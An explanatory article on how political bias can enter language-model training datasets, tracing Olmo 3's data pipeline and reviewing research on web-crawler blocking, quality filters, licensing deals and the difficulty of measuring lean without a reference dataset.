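# Political bias in training datasets for large language models: how it arises and why it is hard to detect without a reference dataset

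## How training datasets are built and what political bias in one means

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text mostly from the web. They then train it on much smaller sets of post-training data, which turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Some of this text is political, such as news reports, opinion columns, party programmes and forum arguments. How much text from each political outlook ends up in the training data depends on which texts developers collect, discard and repeat, and they make most of those choices for reasons unrelated to politics.

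Few developers describe the choices in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, did so for Olmo 3, a family of models it released with the training data in late 2025. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for nearly every step, so a reader can follow a single text through the process.

### From a web page to the pretraining corpus

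Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a city council's vote on rent control. The article can enter the corpus only if a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies their text, has reached it. The Olmo 3 developers took most of their text from 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, the largest public archive made this way. A newspaper can use a robots.txt file to ask named crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. An archived article may well appear several times, because the crawler returns to the same sites.

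The archive stores each page's code, and software extracts the readable text from it. For a story behind a paywall, this may yield only a headline and two sentences. Developers then filter the pages using rules of thumb. The Olmo 3 developers discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition. They then used a small classifier to identify the language of the remaining pages and kept only English text. A complete copy of the rent-control article passes all these filters easily. The two-sentence version may be discarded as too short, and a Spanish-language newspaper's report of the same vote is removed because of its language, regardless of its politics.

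To deduplicate the corpus, the developers first deleted exact duplicates, then near-duplicates that differed only in details such as a header, keeping the most recently crawled version. Last, they searched for passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly eighty words) that recurred across documents, and cut the repeats. A press release that the newspaper quoted at length could be cut from the article but remain elsewhere. Deduplication has a larger effect on how much each text counts. If three hundred newspapers printed a news agency's report of the council vote, the report now counts about as much as a blog post that appeared once. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that frequently copied documents tend to be better, but they preferred a clean corpus to which they could add repetition later.

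Two classifiers then label every document. One assigns it to one of 24 topics, including Politics, using the scheme from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). The other is a quality filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which crawled documents stay in a corpus. Such a classifier needs examples of good text, and developers have chosen very different ones. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI used books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended, with random web pages as the contrast. The Olmo 3 developers used chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from a forum. The rent-control article, written in newspaper style, could score well under the GPT-3 filter but only moderately under the Olmo 3 filter.

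Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter to study it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, they argue that any choice of examples for such a filter implies a value judgement, even though developers tend to treat filtering as neutral. Filtering can also have unintended effects that are political in a loose sense. Wettig and colleagues found that two common filters, one that rates educational value and one that looks for text resembling chatbot conversations, both raised the share of text in the Politics topic, although neither contains any rule about topics. This finding does not show which side that text favours.

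The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each topic and source goes into the training data. The Olmo 3 developers trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, tested them on tasks such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and calculated which mix would score best. That mix was heavy in science and software. None of the tests measured political balance. Within each topic, the quality score then determined how often a document appears. In an example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of documents are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. One article about a council vote could therefore appear seven times in the training data while another about the same vote is left out.

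| Stage (Olmo 3, web pages only) | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Pages from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters and language detection | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Distinct documents in the final mix | 3.15 billion |

About one in eighty crawled pages contributes to the final mix, though many of the discarded pages were copies of pages that stayed. Web pages make up 76 per cent of the finished corpus, and academic papers make up more than half of the rest. A second, much shorter round of training uses selected material. Over a fifth of that material is high-scoring web text, so a favoured article can appear yet again.

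### Post-training data

The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may respond to a question about rent control with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers then use post-training data to train it to answer.

The first kind consists of example answers. Each item pairs a request with a response worth imitating, and the model is trained to predict the response. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo 3 set contains 2,152,112 requests. About 300,000 come from a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and much of the rest is mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Other language models wrote many of the responses. Where a collection included answers from older OpenAI models, the developers replaced them with answers from a newer one, GPT-4.1.

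The next stage trains the model on ranked answers. Each of 259,922 requests has two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the model more likely to produce the better one and less likely to produce the other. Most of this ranking was automated. For some pairs, the developers simply took the better response from a large model and the worse one from a very small model. For others, GPT-4.1 scored several candidates, and the lowest-scoring one became the worse response. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for good outputs. For the version of Olmo 3 that serves as a general assistant, this stage uses mainly math and coding tasks.

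The newspaper article has almost no direct way into these datasets, though it might be there because a user pasted it into a chatbot and asked for a summary. But the datasets can include another model's way of discussing rent control, such as which arguments it puts first, what it describes as settled, and when it declines to take a side. If the model that writes or scores the answers has a political lean, the dataset can end up with the same lean even if nobody wrote a political instruction.

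Pretraining uses far more text than post-training. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the main pretraining corpus of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 4.05 terabytes, the example answers at 3 gigabytes and the ranked answers at 810 megabytes. The example answers are therefore less than a thousandth the size of the pretraining corpus. However, a dataset's size is a poor guide to its influence, because post-training comes last and directly changes how the model replies.

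### What "political bias" means for a dataset

The political bias of a dataset is a systematic difference, not one due to the chance variation of a small sample, between its political mix and that of a stated reference. People most often leave out the reference, but the result depends on it. Suppose a corpus has 600 left-leaning documents and 400 right-leaning ones, a left-to-right ratio of 1.5. Compared with a reference that has equal numbers of each, it is biased to the left. Compared with a collection of web pages in which left-leaning documents are twice as common as right-leaning ones, it is biased to the right. The lean of the corpus, meaning its overall political direction, is leftward in both cases. People disagree about whether the proper reference is the web, the electorate, an even split or something else.

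Even with a reference in hand, "bias" runs together several differences that call for different measurements.

The simplest form of political bias in a dataset is an unequal number of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. For example, when Ceron and colleagues classified documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus, they labeled about 1.8 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning.

Unequal coverage of topics is harder to see. Ceron and colleagues found subjects such as minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing mainly in left-leaning documents, while right-leaning documents focused more on taxation, gun laws and Christianity. A corpus could hold equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents and still contain ten times as much about housing costs as about gun laws. A model trained on it would be trained on far more text about one side's concerns than the other's.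 A filter that removed religious pages as low in educational value could produce a similar gap without assessing any political arguments.

The remaining difference is unequal treatment within a topic. Two reports of the rent-control vote may be alike in length and subject while one quotes only tenants and the other only landlords. A corpus full of the first sort treats the topic unequally, however many articles it holds. Part of this is measurable as stance, meaning support for or opposition to one particular policy. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* documents oppose it, Ceron and colleagues compute

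(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

which runs from −1, where every document that takes a position is opposed, to +1, where every one is in favour. With 300 documents for tighter migration rules and 700 against, the score is −0.4. The measure captures open support and opposition. It would miss an article that takes no position and chooses its quotations carefully.

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset that Ceron and colleagues examined, but documents for and against "law and order" policy are close to balanced in all but one. Someone who counts left- and right-leaning documents and someone who compares stances on law and order could therefore disagree about whether the same dataset is biased without either being wrong.

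### What the left-right axis leaves out

All of these examples place politics on a line from left to right. "Left" usually stands for redistribution, public services and social change, and "right" for markets, low taxes, tradition and firm policing. Political scientists use the line widely because it summarises a lot in one number, and it is hard to do without when there are millions of documents.

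Ceron and colleagues sort documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral, and the neutral class includes both recipes and centrist editorials. They acknowledge that centrism is an ideology, but found the boundary too difficult to draw consistently, even for experts. A plain description of a country's tax system looks apolitical, but a few added sentences on its inefficiencies turn it into an argument. In their sample from the Olmo 3 corpus, about 94 per cent of documents were classed as neutral. A left-to-right ratio is calculated from the other 6 per cent, so it would be the same whether the corpus contained a great deal of centrist argument or none.

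Party systems also differ. A text that calls for a larger welfare state and tighter borders matches the platform of a recognisable group of parties in parts of Europe, but on a single left-right scale its two positions cancel out. Adding a second dimension can help. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models with real parties by having the models predict parliamentary votes, then places both on a two-dimensional map based on the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. However, a measure with more dimensions can still be flawed. The popular Political Compass questionnaire has an economic axis and a social one, and Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reverse-engineered its scoring and showed that it weights the two unequally. The scoring also moves degenerate sets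 of answers towards the centre, so a model that answers mechanically can look moderate.

Disputes between a state and its citizens fit the left-right scale worst. Where a government controls the press, the division that matters may be between official accounts and those of critics, and both camps may hold the same views on taxation. State-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, can read as dry factual reporting. A classifier built to recognise the American left and right has no category for it, so a corpus could contain a large amount of such text without changing its left-to-right ratio.

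### Why the matter is disputed

Part of the disagreement is about whether a political lean is a fault. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean follows from the aims developers pursue when they train models to behave well. If that is right, some of the lean users notice in a chatbot comes from those aims rather than from the crawled text, and correcting that text would not remove it. Ceron and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for models' political positions because many readers take it to mean something that needs correcting. They also do not recommend representing all outlooks equally, since strict equality would have to include defenses of Nazism.

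It is easy to accuse a training dataset of political bias in either direction. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested whether distrust makes chatbots less persuasive, using two warnings about training data. Republicans were told that the data was full of mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, and Democrats that it was full of cable news, posts from X and conservative websites. The warnings were written for the experiment and are not evidence about any real dataset. Still, each sounds plausible to its intended audience, and readers would usually have nothing to check it against.

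Most leading developers do not publish their training data. *OLMo* (2024), which describes a model from the Allen Institute, noted that even developers who let anyone download a model often withheld its pretraining data, and that makers of closed models disclosed less still. Nearly two years later, Ettinger and colleagues reported that the downloadable models used in leading open research on reinforcement learning also came without their pretraining data. Outsiders can count documents in a handful of open corpora, but for most of the chatbots people use, they can examine only the answers.

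## Which websites let AI crawlers in

Anyone can open a website's robots.txt file and see which crawlers its owner wants to keep out. This has let researchers study the first step of data collection on a very large scale, even for companies that publish nothing about their training data.

These files name crawlers such as GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, ClaudeBot, which does the same for Anthropic, and CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl. Companies also run crawlers, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, that fetch a single page when a chatbot user asks about it. A newspaper can block GPTBot and still allow ChatGPT-User.

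### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A site that admits CCBot may still contribute little, because Common Crawl copies only a sample of the web. Answering a question from Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel explained that each registered domain gets a quota of pages, and that the quota depends on the domain's harmonic centrality. For a domain *x*, this is

H(*x*) = Σ 1 / d(*y*, *x*),

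where the sum runs over all other domains *y*, and d(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain that links directly to *x* adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and a domain with no route to *x* adds nothing. The pages themselves come from public links and from sitemaps, the lists of pages that sites publish for crawlers, as Nagel had told Hugo (2023), in *Mixture of questions*.

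A long-established national newspaper has far more incoming links than a new partisan site, so Common Crawl will usually take many more of the newspaper's pages, even though nothing in the selection procedure refers to politics. If the newspaper blocks CCBot, the archive can lose more text than it gains from dozens of obscure sites that allow the crawler.

### Who blocks

Blocking AI crawlers became common after August 2023, when OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, and instructions for blocking it. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, checked the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of them disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, ranging from 79 per cent in the United States to 20 per cent in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked more often (57 per cent) than outlets that began online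 (31 per cent). Tobitt (2026) reported in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* that 79 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler.

Other kinds of website block AI crawlers much less often. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites. Among those with a readable robots.txt file, 16.8 per cent disallowed GPTBot and 17.8 per cent disallowed CCBot. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2 per cent for GPTBot because it counted 715 sites that denied access to the file as blocking all crawlers. Under the official standard, a crawler may treat denied access to the file as permission to crawl.

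None of these counts covers politics. The main study that does is *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), which uses robots.txt files from the million most visited websites. Of these sites, 10.6 per cent disallowed GPTBot, as did a quarter of the top thousand. The political analysis covers 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers judge each outlet's political position and the accuracy of its reporting. GPTBot was disallowed by 34.2 per cent of these outlets. The figure was 55.4 per cent for outlets rated high for factual reporting, 8.4 per cent for mixed and 3.7 per cent for low.

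Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared sites by audience instead of reviewers' judgements. They used an existing scale, built by linking half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recording which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. A score of −1 means that only Democrats shared a site, and +1 that only Republicans did. In the table, sites below −0.5 count as left and sites above +0.5 count as right.

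| Share of sites that disallow GPTBot | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' ratings (3,668 news outlets) | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Audience scale (about 15,200 sites of all kinds) | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

Sites in the political centre are the most likely to block AI crawlers on either measure. This gap is recent. In September 2022, sites with balanced and one-sided audiences disallowed CCBot at about the same rate (2.6 and 3.0 per cent). Left-leaning outlets block almost five times as often as right-leaning ones when reviewers do the rating, but about equally often on the audience scale. The claim that blocking favours the right therefore depends on the reviewers' ratings, and perhaps on looking only at news outlets. Even in the reviewers' ratings, the difference may not be caused by politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report political position and factual reporting separately,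 so right-leaning outlets might block less because more of them are small or have low factual ratings.

### Reputable and misinformation sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, used the same reviewers to study reliability directly. They checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules against any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of the reputable ones disallowed at least one crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI crawlers in their files, while misinformation sites named an average of fewer than one.

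Archived copies of the files show that the share of reputable sites disallowing an AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to 50 per cent by January 2024 and nearly 60 per cent by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. Popularity accounts for only part of the difference. Among sites that blocked AI crawlers, the popularity of the two groups was similar down to about rank 10,000 and diverged below it.

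The gap between reputable and misinformation sites looks smaller for active blocking, where a site refuses to serve a page. To measure this, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each homepage several times, changing only the name their program gave. Requests under the name ClaudeBot were refused by 24.8 per cent of reputable sites and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, another crawler name that many sites block, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both, only one had matching rules in robots.txt. Some of these sites' owners may never have made a decision about AI, since a hosting or security company can apply such blocks for them. Either way, the robots.txt figures make misinformation sites look more open than they are.

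This comparison also provides little evidence about how left-leaning and right-leaning sites differ, because the reputable group combines centrist, centre-left and centre-right outlets, and the misinformation group consists of sites with poor factual ratings, whatever their politics.

### Signs of an effect on training data

If centrist and reliable sites withdraw, partisan text should take up more of each new crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this in FineWeb, a cleaned English collection that the company Hugging Face derives from Common Crawl. Measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, the share from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Over the same period, the share from strongly partisan right-wing outlets rose from 19.3 to 24.8 per cent, and from strongly partisan left-wing outlets from 18.9 to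 22.4 per cent. The paper does not give the base for the partisan shares, which are presumably percentages of the text from rated outlets, since partisan news can hardly make up nearly half of the English web.

On these figures, the ratio of left-wing to right-wing text fell from 0.98 to 0.90, a small shift to the right. But elsewhere in the paper, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compare the periods before and after 2023 and report increases of 54.6 per cent for partisan left sites and 43.5 per cent for partisan right ones, which would be a shift to the left. Partisan text increased in both comparisons, but it is unclear which side gained more. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the growth. Partisan sites may have published more, or attracted more links and so received larger quotas from Common Crawl.

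### Why access does not settle what a corpus contains

Crawlers differ in whether they honour robots.txt. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up their own websites and found that GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot obeyed it, but ByteDance's crawler did not. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that it would honour a single robots.txt entry for refusing AI training in general. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft support the same entry. It also quotes a critic who points out that none of the four companies has promised to stop using Common Crawl or buying text from other scrapers.

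New rules also don't affect old copies, so a developer who combines many years of Common Crawl snapshots, as the Olmo 3 developers did, still gets pages from sites that have since blocked crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. In their sample, over 20 per cent of the text that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from domains that now disallow its crawler, CCBot, from those pages.

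Some publishers want the old copies deleted. *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and in 2025 *The Atlantic* found many of them still in the archive. Common Crawl replied that it had carried out such requests as far as technically possible (PPC Land, *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*). Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, rejected the magazine's accusation that Common Crawl had lied to publishers. The trade body Digital Content Next has since demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting publishers' work and remove what it holds (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*).

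A crawler blocked by one newspaper's site may still find the same news agency report on another's, or a copy in a web archive. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), 23 major news sites now also block the Internet Archive's crawler. Articles may also reach AI firms through resale. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses the search company Brave of getting around paywalls and selling scraped articles to these firms.

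Developers then choose which of the collected pages to train on. In Fast Company Middle East's *Misinformation sites have an open-door policy for AI scrapers*, Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute said that if researchers can identify untrustworthy sites from a list of ratings, developers can presumably exclude them the same way.

### Licensing deals and outlets that stay open on purpose

Some publishers block crawlers to sell access. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, now disallows all crawlers except those on an approved list. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the list includes three OpenAI crawlers. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same arrangement at the *New York Post*, *Bild*, *The Washington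 Post* and *Le Monde*. All these papers appear open in a count of GPTBot blocks, although most other AI companies are supposed to stay out.

A deal between a publisher and an AI company can change access to many sites at once, because one publisher may own dozens of them. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that lifted their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers with OpenAI contracts, such as Condé Nast, which owns *The New Yorker* and *Wired*.

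The early deals favoured the political mainstream. By May 2024 OpenAI had signed with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp. Tani (2024), in *AI companies freeze out partisan media*, describes this group as running from centre-left to centre-right. The conservative *Daily Caller* and *Daily Wire* had received no offers, and OpenAI had not sought a deal for the left-leaning *HuffPost*. The *Daily Caller*'s publisher complained that AI companies were training only on left-leaning news.

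Meta later signed deals with a broader group of publishers. *Meta signs raft of AI content licensing deals* (Ponsford, 2025) lists CNN, *USA Today* and *Le Monde* alongside Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and the *Daily Caller*. How Meta uses the text is less clear. Ponsford describes current articles that Meta's assistant can show and link to, while Digiday's *Meta enters AI licensing fray* describes new and archival material going into the company's language model. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of each publisher's work ends up in a pretraining corpus.

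Other outlets let AI crawlers in for political reasons. The *Daily Wire* told Tani that it did so partly so that AI would not share "the same biases as the establishment press". At that time, two other conservative outlets, the *Daily Caller* and the *Washington Examiner*, blocked them. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that explicitly invited GPTBot. These included right-wing misinformation sites, which Liu and colleagues suspect of wanting to influence models, and shops that may simply want customers. Some propaganda networks appear to publish mainly for crawlers.

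### Blocking and the lean of existing corpora

Judging by the reviewers' ratings, blocking should push newly collected text towards right-leaning and unreliable sites. But audits of existing corpora, including Ceron and colleagues' audit of Olmo 3, find more left-leaning than right-leaning text.

Both can be true, because blocking is expected to have a fairly small effect on the mix. Suppose that all outlets publish equal amounts, crawlers obey every rule, and a corpus contains only recent news. With the reviewers' ratings, 80.4 per cent of left-leaning text and 95.9 per cent of right-leaning text would remain. The ratio of the first share to the second, or retention ratio, is 0.84, which would reduce a left-to-right ratio of 1.8, like that of Olmo 3, to about 1.5. With the audience scale, the retention ratio is 0.997, so the mix would hardly change.

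Blocking could therefore be moving corpora to the right from a starting point well to the left. Researchers can test this on open corpora because Common Crawl records the address and date of every page. They could take snapshots from before August 2023 and count left-leaning and right-leaning documents before and after deleting every page from domains that now block CCBot. The difference would show how much blocking alone can shift the balance. Comparing later snapshots with that result would show whether the corpora have moved as predicted.

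Another possibility is that most left-leaning text comes from sources other than news outlets. The Reuters Institute cites an analysis of C4, an older, cleaned version of Common Crawl, in which 13 per cent of the tokens came from "News and Media", a broad category that included Wikipedia. Much of the other left-leaning text may come from universities, charities and campaign groups, which the ratings of news outlets do not cover. Sorting the left-leaning documents in an open corpus by type of website would show whether this is true.

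The two kinds of study may also define "left" differently. Reviewers rate whole outlets, while auditors classify single documents, and a classifier may label many articles from a "neutral" newspaper as left-leaning. Neutral outlets block AI crawlers the most, so if their articles do tend to count as left-leaning, blocking removes more left-leaning text than the calculation above assumes. Running an auditor's classifier on articles from outlets with known ratings would measure the mismatch.

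Quality filters could also raise the share of left-leaning text after the crawl by removing right-leaning text. Researchers can check this by counting left- and right-leaning documents before and after each filter. None of these tests would reveal how much licensed or purchased text a closed developer has added.

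## Which texts filters and annotators favour

Most quality filters are classifiers trained to distinguish a good set of text, such as Wikipedia articles and books, from a sample of random web pages. The classifier learns which words and phrases separate the two, then scores every crawled page by how closely it resembles the good set. Developers keep the highest-scoring pages.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a perfect classifier of this kind would compute. The score of a page *x* is

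*s*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) / (*g*(*x*) + *w*(*x*)),

where *g*(*x*) is how common such pages are in the good set and *w*(*x*) is how common they are in the web sample. The best scores go to pages that are common in the good set and rare on the web.

The formula applies to political text even though nobody labels the pages by politics. If pages differed only in their lean, with 60 per cent of the good set leaning left, 40 per cent leaning right and the web evenly split, left-leaning pages would score 0.55 and right-leaning pages 0.44. A developer who kept the top half would keep only left-leaning pages. Real classifiers respond to thousands of features, most of them unrelated to politics, so any such effect should be much weaker. Still, the good set acts as an unstated reference, and a filter can exaggerate the good set's differences from the web. When Nait Saada and colleagues kept only a small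 share of pages, some of the resulting models predicted the good set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

### The school newspaper test

Gururangan and colleagues tested their rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools, which they could match with census and election data for the surrounding area.

School newspapers from urban, wealthy, educated and Democratic-leaning areas scored higher. These traits often occur together, so Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 968 schools to estimate the contribution of each. The effects were modest. On a 100-point scale, the average score was one point higher for every extra 14 percentage points of urban population, or for every extra 17 points of adults with degrees. Together, the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

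That regression left out how people voted. An appendix adds the Republican share of each county's vote in 2016, and the picture changes.

| Effect on a school's average score (scale 0 to 1) | Without vote share | With vote share |
|---|---|---|
| County population: all rural instead of all urban | −0.069 | −0.021 (not significant) |
| Adults with degrees: all instead of none | +0.059 | +0.067 |
| Doubling of home values | +0.010 | +0.003 (not significant) |
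| Republican vote: all instead of none | not included | −0.114 |

On these figures, a school in a county that voted 70 per cent Republican would score about 4.6 points lower than a similar school in a county that voted 30 per cent Republican. Gururangan and colleagues nevertheless prefer the version without vote share, because they consider wealth and geography more plausible causes of differences in students' writing than parents' politics, and they regard the 2016 election as unusual. Their preference is reasonable, but the data cannot settle the question because rural counties so often vote Republican. A county's vote also does not indicate the political lean, if any, of a student's article. The test shows that the filter gave higher scores to writing from Democratic-leaning places, but not that it scored left-leaning arguments higher than right-leaning ones.

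Subject and style affected scores more than place did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, with length and pronoun use held equal. Pieces that used "I" or "you" scored about five points lower. A filter like this would therefore increase the amount of impersonal political commentary in a corpus, whichever side it came from.

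Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factual ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones, and found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.085). An article alleging that the German government was starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. If reliable sites block crawlers and unreliable ones do not, this filter would do little to correct the imbalance.

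### Blocklists and website self-descriptions

A cruder filter deletes any page that contains a forbidden word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the filter used for C4, whose word list was first made to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. These dialect labels are approximate because they were assigned by a model trained on tweets and census data. Less than a third of a sample of removed documents belonged to clusters of mainly sexual text. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics.

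The filter was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage laws. This may have reduced the number of pages on both sides of the debate, since opponents use many of the same words as supporters. Dodge and colleagues did not count the two sides separately.

Developers can also block whole sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in web addresses. A list that long could exclude a partisan site from a corpus without anyone having read its articles.

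In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who was behind them, then ran ten filters on a sample page from each site. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32 per cent of the pages from news and media sites, over three times the average rate. A filter trained on Wikipedia kept 26 per cent of the pages from research and university sites.

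The filters also favoured some groups other than journalists and academics. One filter, which measures how predictable a page is to a small language model trained on Wikipedia, kept 19 per cent of pages from the "god, church" group, almost twice the average. Christianity features more in right-leaning documents, so a filter like this might favour right-leaning text.

### Wikipedia as a source and a standard

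Wikipedia can make up a very small share of training text. It was about 3 per cent of GPT-3's training data, according to Dodge and colleagues, and together with Wikibooks it is 0.04 per cent of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus. It may have more influence as a standard for judging other text. The developers of GPT-3 and of Google's PaLM put Wikipedia in their good sets. For LLaMA, Meta used the pages that Wikipedia cites as the good set, so the filter also depends on which sources Wikipedia's editors accept. In 2017 they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally too unreliable to cite.

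Critics see a left lean in Wikipedia's articles themselves. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) measured the tone of passages that mention public figures and found it somewhat more negative for those on the American right. Defenders can point to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. By that standard, the difference in tone could reflect differences in press coverage or in the figures' conduct. Critics reply that the choice of reliable sources is itself slanted, so the two sides disagree about what Wikipedia should be compared with.

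In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, Greenstein and Zhu (2018) used *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as an explicit reference for Wikipedia's articles on American politics. They counted phrases typical of Democratic and Republican politicians in articles on the same subjects from both encyclopaedias. Wikipedia leaned more towards the Democrats, but its articles were also longer, and the amount of bias per word hardly differed. Heavily revised Wikipedia articles came closer to *Britannica*.

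Gururangan and colleagues cite evidence that women and rural residents are under-represented among Wikipedia's editors, and that a small group of editors writes most of the text. The Reddit links that often accompany Wikipedia in good sets come from users with a clearer political skew. In 2016, 43 per cent of Reddit's users identified as liberal and 19 per cent as conservative. The ten most common sites in an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection include the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*, but also the *Daily Mail*.

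Measuring Wikipedia's political lean would not show how a filter built on it behaves. Lucy and colleagues trained two filters on Wikipedia using different methods, and their rankings of website topics agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Changing the good set also has a large effect. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied two filters with different good sets to the same web pages and counted mentions of people. The Wikipedia filter removed 11 to 17 per cent of the mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin, and the filter based on Reddit links removed 33 to 45 per cent.

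### Filters that copy a language model's ratings

Many recent filters use a language model in place of a good set. For FineWeb-Edu, developers had Meta's Llama-3-70B rate sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Rating the whole web this way would cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and ran it on every page. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

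Critics of a Wikipedia-based filter can read Wikipedia, but a filter built on a model's ratings relies on whatever that model treats as educational. That depends on the model's instructions and on its own, often undisclosed, training data. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) describes a filter built on ratings from GPT-4o mini and acknowledges that a model judge "introduces some bias". The choice of judge also affects which texts end up in the corpus. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German corpus whose developers tried three models as judges and chose Llama-3.3-70B because they found the ratings from the other two worse.

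Such filters also favour text written in the style of Wikipedia. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in that style while preserving their information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three filters, 5 to 7 per cent of the pages passed the usual threshold after rewriting, although the originals had scored 2 or lower. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria as the model judge, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The usual gap is probably smaller, because the sample favoured pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

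The filter could therefore accept a think tank's report but reject a transcript of a radio phone-in that makes the same political argument. If one side publishes more of its arguments in an encyclopaedic style, the filter will favour that side. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that people with an agenda could rewrite their material to pass the filter.

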